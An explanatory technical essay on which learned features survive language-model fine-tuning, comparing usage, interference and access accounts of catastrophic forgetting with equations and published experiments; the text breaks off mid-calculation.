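# Which learned features survive fine-tuning, and why some concepts are forgotten

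## Features, fine-tuning and what counts as forgetting

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Large language models usually go through at least two rounds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a broad body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on something narrower, such as examples of helpful answers or correct computer code.

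Fine-tuning usually improves a model at the narrow task it is trained on, but often makes it worse at things it could do before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in 1989. The damage is uneven. For example, fine-tuning a translation model on a few languages may either improve or ruin its translation of other languages, according to *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025).

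Researchers explain the unevenness in three ways. On the usage account, fine-tuning keeps and strengthens whatever the new task uses, while the rest weakens. On the interference account, old knowledge disappears when new learning changes weights or internal directions that the two share. On the access account, most of what looks lost is still in the network, and only the route from it to the output has changed. "Usage account" is a label for a family of claims with no single founding paper. The accounts partly answer different questions, so more than one can be true of the same model.

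Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small language model of about 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French from one sentence to the next. They then trained it further on English alone. Its French output collapsed within the first hundred steps. Whether the model had forgotten French by then depends on what was happening inside it.

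### Features as directions

When a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the layer's activations. In the bilingual model the list has 512 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. A feature is a concept or pattern that the network represents in that space: "this text is French", say, or "this passage is about ships". The usual working assumption is that every feature has its own direction, and that the activations are a weighted sum of those directions. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write it as

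$$a(x) = f_1(x)\,\phi_1 + f_2(x)\,\phi_2 + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\phi_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present. For a French sentence about ships, $f_i(x)$ is large for both the French feature and the ship feature, and the layer's activations are roughly the sum of their vectors.

"Feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They tentatively preferred the last.

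A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores extra features along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. It is less certain that large language models do the same, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in them as a hypothesis.

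Superposition causes interference when later layers recover one feature from the sum. The computation that recovers a feature is called its readout. In the simplest case, the readout is a vector $r_i$ whose dot product with the activations is approximately $f_i(x)$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through the pentagon example, with one of the five directions representing French. If French alone is active at strength 1, projecting the activations onto its direction gives 1. If a neighbouring feature is also active at strength 1, the result is about 1.31, because directions 72 degrees apart overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The error is tolerable as long as the two features seldom occur together.

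A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that estimates a real model's feature directions, which are not known in advance. It takes the activations $x$ of one layer, computes a much longer list $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the activations as $W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while keeping most of the list at zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is then an estimate of one feature direction. The SAEs that *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes have ten thousand to a hundred thousand features, of which only hundreds are active at a time. The analysis misses whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.

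Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to look for French features in existing models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B. They ranked features by average activation on French text minus average activation on text in nine other languages. Then they erased the top French features by subtracting their components from the activations as the model ran. Prediction of French text got much worse, while prediction of other languages changed far less, so the model uses these features to predict French. However, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so the two languages were not cleanly separated.

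SAE features are still estimates, and different SAE training runs can produce different sets. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely using certain ordinary neurons as using SAE features, so an SAE's dictionary is one of several useful descriptions.

### What a training step changes

Fine-tuning acts on features only through the weights. Write $\theta$ for all the weights, $L$ for the error on the current batch of examples and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. One step is

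$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ holds, for each weight, how fast the error rises as that weight increases. Since French and English sentences pass through the same weights, a step computed on English can move the activations for French. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, give the size of the effect for a single linear layer. If training on input $b$ calls for a change $-\delta_b$ in the layer's output, the output for an old input $a$ shifts by $-\eta\,(k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$, where $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the two inputs as they arrive at the layer. An old input at right angles to the new one stays where it was. One that resembles it gets dragged along.

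The sources of the push differ. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given text, word by word. At the start of a sentence, the bilingual model puts about half its probability on French openings, but the English-only text never contains one. Each training step therefore lowers the score of every French opening in proportion to the probability the model still gives it, and raises the score of the English word that came next. The push is strong at first and weakens as French becomes improbable.

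In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If French and English answers score equally well, RL does not systematically push the model towards either language, whereas SFT on English text pushes it away from French even when a French answer would have been acceptable. RL can still cause forgetting. In experiments on maths and coding problems, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) records prompts that a model learned to solve and later failed during the same run. Mixing earlier successful answers back into training, a form of replay, preserved more of what the model could solve given many attempts.

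Weight decay does not depend on the training examples. At each step it multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a small constant, so a weight shrinks steadily towards zero unless gradient updates counteract the decay. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00006 and a decay constant of 0.1 in their bilingual runs. Over 100,000 steps, those settings alone would cut a weight that receives no gradient updates to about 55 per cent of its original size. Random sampling also changes the weights, because each batch's gradient is noisy and keeps moving them even after the average error has stopped falling.

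### Four meanings of "forgotten"

In the simplest sense, a model has forgotten something when it no longer produces it. Luo and colleagues tested for this by having the model write 1,024 passages from an empty prompt and using a classifier to count the French sentences. For tasks with right answers, the equivalent is output accuracy, the standard measure of behavioural forgetting. Such measures cannot distinguish a model that has lost French from one that no longer has occasion to use it. Changing the prompt sometimes can. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording the request brought back a lost ability. Luo and colleagues also varied the prompt, giving the model French sentences and asking for the first word of an English continuation. The model's predictions of French words deteriorated quickly, but its ability to use French context to predict English lasted longer.

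A second possibility is that the readout no longer matches the features. If training rotates the whole pentagon by 90 degrees but the French readout keeps its old direction, the readout returns 0 for French, even though the five features are as distinct as before. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* with a network whose internal features have only swapped places. Its accuracy on the old task collapses, although no information is missing. They test for this with a linear probe. They freeze the network, train a new linear readout on data from the old task, and compare its accuracy before and after training on the new task. If the original output fails but the new probe succeeds, the problem is downstream of the representation.

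Refitting the readout helps less when a feature's direction has faded or come to overlap others. If training halves the length of the French vector in the pentagon, a readout twice as long restores the French signal to 1 but also doubles the neighbour's false contribution, from 0.31 to 0.62. If the neighbour instead rotates to within 36 degrees of the French vector, its contribution rises to 0.81. Masip and colleagues conclude that later layers cannot undo this kind of loss, whereas a mismatched readout can be repaired when the features are well separated. They also note that fading alone does not make a feature less clear if its direction is perpendicular to all the others. A falling probe score is the usual sign of such damage. To tell fading from overlap, a researcher has to compare the feature vectors before and after training, for instance with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on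 several models at once.

In the strictest sense, forgetting means that nobody can recover the information. Researchers usually test this by briefly retraining the model on the old material and checking whether the ability returns faster than it would in a model that never had it. Luo and colleagues retrained their model on bilingual text, starting from several points in its English-only run, and did the same with a model that had only ever seen English and one with random weights. When retraining started from early points in the run, French came back at once. Relearning was markedly slower from points after the model's internal representation of French had begun to degrade. Degradation that makes recovery difficult is called representational forgetting.

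Unlearning, the deliberate removal of something a network has learned, can change a network's outputs while leaving traces of the removed material inside it. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, applied several removal methods to image classifiers. One method, SCRUB, reduced accuracy on the removed class to zero, the same as in networks trained from scratch without that class. But on a scale of internal similarity where 1 means identical, the SCRUB network scored only 0.52 against those networks, while another network trained without the class scored 0.80. Across the methods, these leftover traces made the removed class easier to relearn.

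The tests need careful baselines, because a probe may succeed using things the model learned elsewhere. For example, someone could train a passable French probe on a model that has seen only English, because the two languages share words. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raised this objection to Davari and colleagues' finding that representations forget little. They measured forgetting relative to what the network had gained from the task. If a probe scores 60 per cent before a task, 70 after it and 61 later on, the drop is only 9 points, but that is nine-tenths of the gain. Their image classifiers lost nearly all the gain, and probes did almost as well on a control network that had never trained on the task. Their networks learned a series of small tasks from random weights, so the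 result does not carry over directly to a pretrained language model, but the same kind of control is appropriate there.

A failed probe is not conclusive either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that activations can be an exact weighted sum of features even when a linear probe cannot extract every one of them. Relearning speed is also confounded by suppression of the output. In a companion experiment on an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues found that relearning slowed while probe accuracy was still close to perfect, because retraining first had to undo increasingly strong suppression.

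### What the three accounts predict

English-only training affects the bilingual model's features in different ways. The ship feature keeps its old function. A feature that marks the start of a sentence used to make both French and English openings more likely, but now has to do so only for English ones, so its new use conflicts with its old one. English text never activates the feature for French verb endings.

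| Account | Used consistently (ships) | Used in conflict (sentence start) | Not used (French verb endings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Survives and strengthens | Survives, reshaped for the new use | Weakens |
| Interference | Survives | Suffers the worst damage | Survives if its weights and direction are separate; degrades if it shares them |
| Access | Survives and still reaches the output | Old use stays stored while the output follows the new one | Stays stored; a prompt or brief retraining brings it back |

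Finding the ship feature intact would favour none of the accounts. Their predictions differ most for features in conflict and features that the new task does not use. The usage account also needs a cause for the weakening of unused features. In the toy model of Masip and colleagues, a feature that is absent from the new task receives no gradient, so any weakening would have to come from weight decay, noise or damage through shared weights. The result of any test may also depend on when it is run. The access account fits the French of Luo and colleagues' model well about 100 steps into English-only training, but much less well by step 100,000.

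## The view that fine-tuning keeps the features it uses

The usage account starts from a fact about gradients: a training step changes a weight only if a signal passed through that weight and the result affected the error. For a weight that carries activation $x_j$ into unit $i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j$$

where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the error rises as the input to unit $i$ increases. When the bilingual model reads English, its feature for French verb endings has an activation of zero, so the weights leading out of that feature get no gradient. When the text is about ships, the ship feature is active, and giving it more influence over the next word would usually reduce the error, so the step strengthens it. Researchers call this sorting of responsibility credit assignment.

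Fine-tuning strengthens a feature when the feature is active and strengthening it would lower the training loss. Being active is not enough by itself, as the sentence-start feature shows: it is active in English text too, but each fine-tuning step weakens its link to French openings.

### Credit assignment in shard theory

The clearest statements of this idea in the alignment literature come from shard theory, a proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner about how people and RL systems acquire values. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. Credit assignment then "upweights and generalizes" the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend.

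Turner applied the argument to artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If a developer rewards an agent for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the agent's recognition of rubbish and its routines for picking it up. Turner thought the error signals of supervised learning work in a similar way. He also suggested that updates tend to build on concepts a learner already has. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

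Turner later withdrew part of this. His original essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he added a note that this "is not true in general". Suppose an agent turns left and earns a reward while one of its active features was pushing it to the right. The update makes turning left more likely, so it weakens that feature. Turner now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The writer Gwern rejects Turner's larger thesis, that trained agents will not generally pursue reward for its own sake, for a broad range of RL algorithms, as *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes. The usage account relies only on the description of how updates work, which does not depend on the larger thesis.

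Credit assignment is imprecise and sometimes strengthens a computation that was active by coincidence. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) explains that this need not matter much over a long run of training, because such a computation precedes bad outcomes about as often as good ones and its gains do not accumulate. A computation that reliably helps gains more "staying power" with each success. Udell expected the theory to have implications for supervised learning too, though he thought the programme as a whole would probably not succeed. Neither he nor Turner gave a reason for a computation to weaken when nothing activates it.

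### A growth equation

The smallest network that shows existing features getting a head start has two layers and no nonlinearities. Consider a single feature whose presence in the input, $x$, has mean zero and variance $c$. If the feature never appears in the training data, $c$ is zero. A weight $w_1$ writes the feature into the hidden layer and a weight $w_2$ reads it out, so the output is $w_2 w_1 x$. The training data call for an output of $s x$. Call $a = w_1 w_2$ the feature's strength and $s$ its target. Half the average squared error is then $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,(s-a)^2$, and gradient descent in small steps gives

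$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = c\,w_2\,(s-a), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = c\,w_1\,(s-a)$$

where time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Two weights that start equal stay equal, so $w_1^2 = w_2^2 = a$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = w_2\frac{dw_1}{dt} + w_1\frac{dw_2}{dt} = c\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s-a) = 2ac\,(s-a)$$

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived and solved this equation for inputs with $c = 1$. Allowing for other values of $c$, the time a feature takes to go from strength $a_0$ to strength $a_1$ is

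$$t = \frac{1}{2cs}\,\ln\frac{a_1(s-a_0)}{a_0(s-a_1)}$$

The table applies the two formulas to six features.

| Feature | Starting strength | Variance $c$ | Target $s$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established and needed | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Reaches 0.9 after 1.1 time units |
| Faint and needed | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | Reaches 0.9 after 3.4 time units |
| Needed, but seldom active | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | Reaches 0.9 after 110 time units |
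| Active, but too strong for the new task | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Falls to 0.3 after 2.2 time units |
| Absent | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays at 0 |
| Never active | Any | 0 | Any | Does not change |

The established feature at first grows about 25 times as fast as the faint one because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so a feature with two small weights gets small updates to both. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which extends this line of theory to a common type of nonlinear network, stresses how much a hidden layer changes the course of learning. Without a hidden layer, the equation would be $da/dt = c\,(s-a)$, and the faint feature would grow faster than the established one because it has further to go.

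A feature stays at zero only if both of its weights are zero. Saxe and colleagues point out that even this equilibrium is unstable, so a slight disturbance starts the feature growing. A more important case for fine-tuning is a pretrained network that already represents a feature but does not use it for a particular output, so $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. The feature's strength as defined here is zero, but $w_2$ begins to grow immediately. With $c = s = 1$, the strength reaches 0.9 after about 1.5 time units, less than half the time the faint feature needs, so connecting an old feature to a new output is faster than building a feature almost from nothing.

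An established feature can also keep a new one from growing. Suppose two features always appear together and their contributions to the output add up. One starts at 0.5, the other at 0.01, and the task needs a total of $s = 1$. The equation for each becomes $da_i/dt = 2a_i c\,(s - a_1 - a_2)$, so both grow by the same proportion until the total reaches 1. They finish at about 0.98 and 0.02. On its own, the second feature would have reached 1, but the first removed the error that would have driven its growth. If real networks behave like this, fine-tuning should mostly build on features the model already has.

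Real networks are not linear, and their features are not independent. Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with simulations of two networks, a linear one that started from small random weights and a nonlinear one. Both had to associate 32 items with properties generated from a branching tree of categories. The predicted curves were a reasonable approximation in both cases, though Saxe and colleagues warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. The equation is best read as showing that gradient descent can favour existing features without any special rule for protecting them.

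### Evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing machinery

In one early test on a language model, fine-tuning on arithmetic improved a skill that the model already had. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta that is weak by current standards. They gave it sentences placing seven objects in seven lettered boxes, then asked what was in one of the boxes. Llama-7B answered correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing among the objects. Two versions further trained on arithmetic problems scored 82 per cent, although those problems did not involve boxes. A third version, Vicuna, was further trained on conversations and scored 67 per cent.

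Prakash and colleagues first identified the parts of the original model that solve the problem. They used path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from a scrambled version of the problem and records how far the probability of the right answer falls. This identified 72 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some of these heads work out the position of the right object, others pass that position along, and a final group uses it to fetch the object's name. To test the 72 heads alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average. The 72 heads still answered 66 per cent of problems correctly, as many as the whole model. Random sets of the same size answered almost none correctly.

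Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads inside the fine-tuned models. In the two arithmetic models, these heads alone reached 73 and 72 per cent, better than the whole original Llama-7B, so the original mechanism had survived. But the full arithmetic models were 16 points better than the original, and the 72 heads account for only six or seven of those points. When they searched the arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included almost all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones, so fine-tuning both strengthened the mechanism and added more heads to it.

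Prakash and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism had stayed compatible between models. They ran the original and an arithmetic model on the same problem and copied the outputs of selected heads from the arithmetic model into the original. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough for the original model to match the arithmetic model's accuracy. This would probably have failed if fine-tuning had moved the information into directions that the original model's later layers could not use.

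The result fits the growth equation well but does not fully test the usage account. Nobody measured how much the arithmetic problems had used the entity-tracking heads, and inferring that they did from the heads' improvement is close to assuming the conclusion. A stronger test would measure each head's contribution at the start of fine-tuning and use it to predict which heads change. The experiment also followed only one skill, which improved, so it does not show what happens to skills that arithmetic training neglects. Prakash and colleagues said that it would take more tasks and models to establish whether the pattern is typical.

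RL offers a broader but coarser comparison. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of language models with about seven billion weights each. One member of each pair had been through SFT, and the other had gone on to further training with RL or a related method. They used maths questions that both members answered correctly, at similar length. For each connection between an earlier and a later block of the model, they estimated how much the error would change if the connection were cut:

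$$I = -\langle \nabla_H L,\; O\rangle$$

Here $O$ is the signal the earlier block sends, and $\nabla_H L$ is the sensitivity of the error to the later block's input. They call the average size of $I$ over all connections "activation intensity".

In three of the four pairs, intensity mostly rose after RL. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, it rose by 7 per cent in DeepSeek-Math and 13 per cent in Mistral, using the first half of a typical answer's length. But on college-level problems, DeepSeek-Math's intensity fell slightly at three of the four answer lengths tested and rose only at the longest. The fourth pair, built on Qwen2.5, showed no stable pattern. It used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, whereas the other three used RL methods in which the model keeps writing new answers as it learns. Zhang and colleagues attribute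 the different result to this. They may be right, but the model family could also explain it, because the only DPO pair came from a different family than the DeepSeek-Math and Mistral pairs.

The usage account predicts stronger signals on the trained subject. The same study also found that importance became more evenly spread across connections. In DeepSeek-Math on MATH, a measure of how far a few connections dominate fell from 303 to 189. Under the growth equation, strong features pull ahead only for a while. Each slows as it approaches its target, and weaker ones that the task also needs can catch up. Concentration can therefore rise or fall depending on how far training has gone, which makes this finding a weak test. The intensity score is also hard to interpret, because it rises if a connection carries a larger signal or if the error becomes more sensitive to the same signal. And because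 Zhang and colleagues averaged over the whole network, their figures cannot show whether the connections that grew were the ones the model had already used for maths.

### The missing decay

This supports half of the usage account, but the other half, that unused features weaken, does not follow from credit assignment. A feature that the new data never activate gets no gradient. In Masip and colleagues' toy model, for example, setting $c = 0$ in the growth equation makes $da/dt$ zero whatever the feature's strength.

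A feature does decay if it still appears in the input but the task has no use for it. Its target is then zero while $c$ stays positive, so its strength falls towards zero. Saxe and colleagues' solutions include such features, but they assume that every pattern keeps occurring in the input. The network therefore actively learns to ignore these features. English-only training would have this effect on a feature that English text activates and that wrongly predicts French, but not on the French verb endings.

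The usage account therefore has to rely on weight decay or noise to weaken idle features. Weight decay is simple to add. If each weight shrinks at rate $\lambda$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2ac\,(s-a) - 2\lambda a$$

An idle feature now decays exponentially, as $a_0 e^{-2\lambda t}$. A feature in use settles at $s - \lambda/c$, where the gradient replaces what decay removes. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $c = s = 1$, a feature in use settles at 0.99, while an idle feature loses half its strength every 35 time units. If $cs$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the feature fades to zero even though the task uses it now and then. With weight decay included, the model therefore matches the usage account, in that features survive if training uses them often enough and otherwise disappear.

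How much idle features fade depends on the training settings. With the bilingual model's learning rate and decay constant, an idle two-weight feature would fall to about 30 per cent of its strength over 100,000 steps. Over the first hundred steps, when the model's French output collapsed, it would lose about 0.1 per cent.

Noise is a less convincing candidate, because sampling noise reaches a weight through the same product $\delta_i x_j$ as the rest of the gradient. If a feature is inactive in every example, the weights leading out of it receive no noise either. Noise can still damage the feature through weights that it shares with active ones, but this is a form of interference, which is the rival account's explanation.

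### Concepts lost outside the new task

Vision models do lose concepts that fine-tuning leaves out. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues studied CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of its image network on each of ten classification tasks. They then tested each copy on the other datasets with linear probes, so a mismatched readout alone could not explain a fall in accuracy.

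After ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, probe accuracy on the other datasets, which included textures, traffic signs and satellite images, fell by 11 points on average. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories, it fell by only about one point. Feature usage could partly explain the difference, since reading digits needs few of CLIP's features, while telling a thousand kinds of object apart needs many. But a narrow task doesn't always cause a large drop, as fine-tuning on car models alone lowered accuracy by less than two points.

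Overwriting could explain the same losses, because learning to read house numbers can disturb weights that the network also uses to recognise a texture. Concepts that the new task does not use are exposed to this disturbance too, so measuring their decline cannot show whether disuse or overwriting caused it.

Mukhoti and colleagues reported a peak learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay constant of 0.1, so weight decay removed at most one millionth of a weight's value per step. Multiplying that by the number of steps gives an upper limit on how much an idle weight could have shrunk. The last two columns below show the average change in probe accuracy on other datasets after ordinary fine-tuning and after a modified version designed to preserve CLIP's features.

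| Fine-tuning task | Approximate steps | Most an idle weight could shrink | Ordinary fine-tuning | With features preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 5,700 | 0.6% | −11.1 points | −0.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 4,700 | 0.5% | −8.8 | +1.8 |
| Satellite images | 1,800 | 0.2% | −5.7 | +0.9 |
| Car models | 2,200 | 0.2% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 10% | −1.3 | +0.1 |

Passive decay was far too small to explain the losses. Even a feature that depended on ten idle weights in a row would have lost less than 6 per cent of its strength in the house-number run, and a new probe can compensate for a uniform loss. The ImageNet run had the most decay and did the least damage.

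The modified version of fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Mukhoti and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the network's activations at five depths move away from those of the original CLIP. They computed it only on images from the new task. In the house-number run, the network therefore had to keep responding to house numbers much as before, but the training included no texture or traffic-sign images. This protected the other concepts almost completely, and accuracy on house numbers dropped by only a third of a point.

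A penalty on house-number images cannot change a weight that those images leave idle, because its gradient there is zero too. If the other concepts had faded through disuse, the penalty should not have preserved them. It did, so it must have worked through weights and features that house numbers activate. A defender of the usage account could answer that photographs of house numbers faintly activate many of CLIP's texture and shape features, and that the penalty helped maintain them. That is possible, but then those features were never idle, and ordinary fine-tuning damaged them by changing them.

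## The view that new learning overwrites shared features

The CLIP result fits the explanation that new learning damages old knowledge because both depend on the same weights. McCloskey and Cohen proposed this in 1989, at the start of research on forgetting in neural networks, after training a small network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums that add 1 and a single digit, in either order, until it got them all right. It was then trained on the 17 sums that involve adding 2. Its score on the old sums dropped to 20 per cent within five trials, 1 per cent after ten and zero by the fifteenth.

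People do not usually forget like this. In an earlier psychology experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and they forgot the old pairs only gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found rapid forgetting in networks built as models of human memory. He also found that as a network learned more, it could become worse at telling the items it had studied from new ones.

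French argued that forgetting came largely from overlap between the network's internal representations. If two sums activate many of the same hidden units, correcting the network's answer to one disturbs its answer to the other. He tested this by adding a training step that slightly raised the activation of the most active hidden units and lowered that of the rest, so that each item came to rely on only a few units. The network then forgot much less, provided it did not have too many items to learn. But networks with such sparse representations were worse at handling new examples, because overlap lets a network apply what it learned from one example to another.

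### When one task's gradient harms another

Suppose a network has learned task A and is now training on task B. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the error on each task. A step on B changes the weights by $-\eta g_B$, so the error on A changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives this formula as the step-by-step account of forgetting. Training on B also improves A when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their inner product positive, and makes A worse when they point in opposing directions. The product is zero if the tasks depend on entirely separate weights.

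For a single linear layer, the inner product is the overlap between an old and a new input, $k_a \cdot k_b$, multiplied by a second factor:

$$g_a \cdot g_b = (k_a \cdot k_b)\,(\delta_a \cdot \delta_b)$$

Here $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ are the gradients of the two errors with respect to the layer's output, so the second factor shows whether the same change to the output would reduce both errors. When the inputs overlap positively, the step does harm only if the two errors require conflicting changes. They do for the bilingual model's sentence openings, but mostly not for its passages about ships.

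Engineers use the formula to reduce forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes removing from each update the part that lies along stored gradients from old tasks. To first order, the update then doesn't change the loss on those tasks. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes rewarding the network during training when gradients from different examples agree. This encourages it to share weights between those examples and to use separate weights for examples whose gradients conflict.

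The formula holds only for small steps. If the network has just learned A perfectly, $g_A$ is zero and the formula predicts no change. The first damage then comes from the curvature of A's error, which the formula leaves out. Once the weights have moved away from the optimum, $g_A$ is no longer zero and the inner product helps predict further changes in A's error.

Forgetting can also depend on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which combine the current gradient with a fading average of earlier ones. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, studied how this affects forgetting in three language models of 135 to 600 million weights. The models learned to classify the sentiment of short texts, then to sort news stories by topic. In all 18 runs, the total probability they gave to the old answer words fell. Ruscio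 and colleagues replayed 13 of the runs step by step and found that the current gradients, added up over training, pushed towards keeping the old answers. The drop came mainly from stored gradients that the new task had produced five or more steps earlier.

A prediction from the current gradient alone would therefore have had the wrong sign. The formula worked much better once Ruscio and colleagues replaced $-\eta g_B$ with Adam's full weight update. Among sampled steps in two of the model families, they found 19 large increases in old-task error that passed their numerical checks. In 17 of these, the first-order term was larger than the remainder. These were small models giving one-word answers, so the proportion could differ for longer text.

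Clearing the stored gradients partway through training lowered the final error on the old task in all six Adam runs. In the Pythia models, however, the advantage nearly disappeared between models that had made equal progress on the new task. Much of the benefit there seems to have come from learning the new task more slowly.

### A model of features and readouts

An inner product of gradients describes the harm to a whole task. To follow individual features, Masip and colleagues built what they call the feature-reader model. Its input is a list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, none of them negative. Each task has its own readout, a vector $w$ that turns the usual weighted sum of feature vectors into a prediction:

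$$\hat{y}(x) = w \cdot \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Training can rotate a feature vector or change its length, which may leave the feature overlapping others, faded or misaligned with its old readout. Masip and colleagues measure how distinct a feature remains by its allocated capacity, a quantity taken from earlier work on superposition:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

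The sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each has a capacity of 0.4, and the total is 2, the number of dimensions. For the two features $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the inner product is 0.6, so each has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.36) \approx 0.74$. Halving the length of $\phi_1$ would reduce its capacity to 0.41 and raise that of $\phi_2$ to 0.92.

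The next step is to work out how training on a new task moves these vectors. For one example with target $y$, let the error be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$. Its gradient with respect to $\phi_i$ is $(\hat{y}-y)\,f_i(x)\,w$. Averaging over the new task's examples gives the expected change in one step:

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\left(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\right) w$$

Here $w$ is the new task's readout, and $\gamma_j = w\cdot\phi_j$ is how strongly it responds to feature $j$. The co-activation $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i(x)f_j(x)$ over the new examples, so it is large when features $i$ and $j$ are often strongly active together. The contribution $\beta_i$ is the average of $y\,f_i(x)$, which shows whether feature $i$ tends to accompany high or low targets. The sum over $j$ covers all features, including $i$ itself.

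The bracket is the difference between what the model predicts when feature $i$ is active and what it should predict. The step moves $\phi_i$ backwards along $w$ if the prediction is too high and forwards if it is too low. At the same time, the readout moves along the feature vectors, weighted by the same brackets. With a single feature, these are the dynamics behind the growth equation.

Suppose the old task's readout is $(0.8, 0.6)$. It responds to $\phi_1$ with a value of 0.80. The new task's readout is $(0, 1)$, which responds to feature 1 with 0 and to feature 2 with 0.8. Let $\Sigma_{11} = 1$, $\Sigma_{12} = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and suppose that feature 1 has no contribution to the new task, so $\beta_1 = 0$. The bracket is then

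$$0 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.4$$

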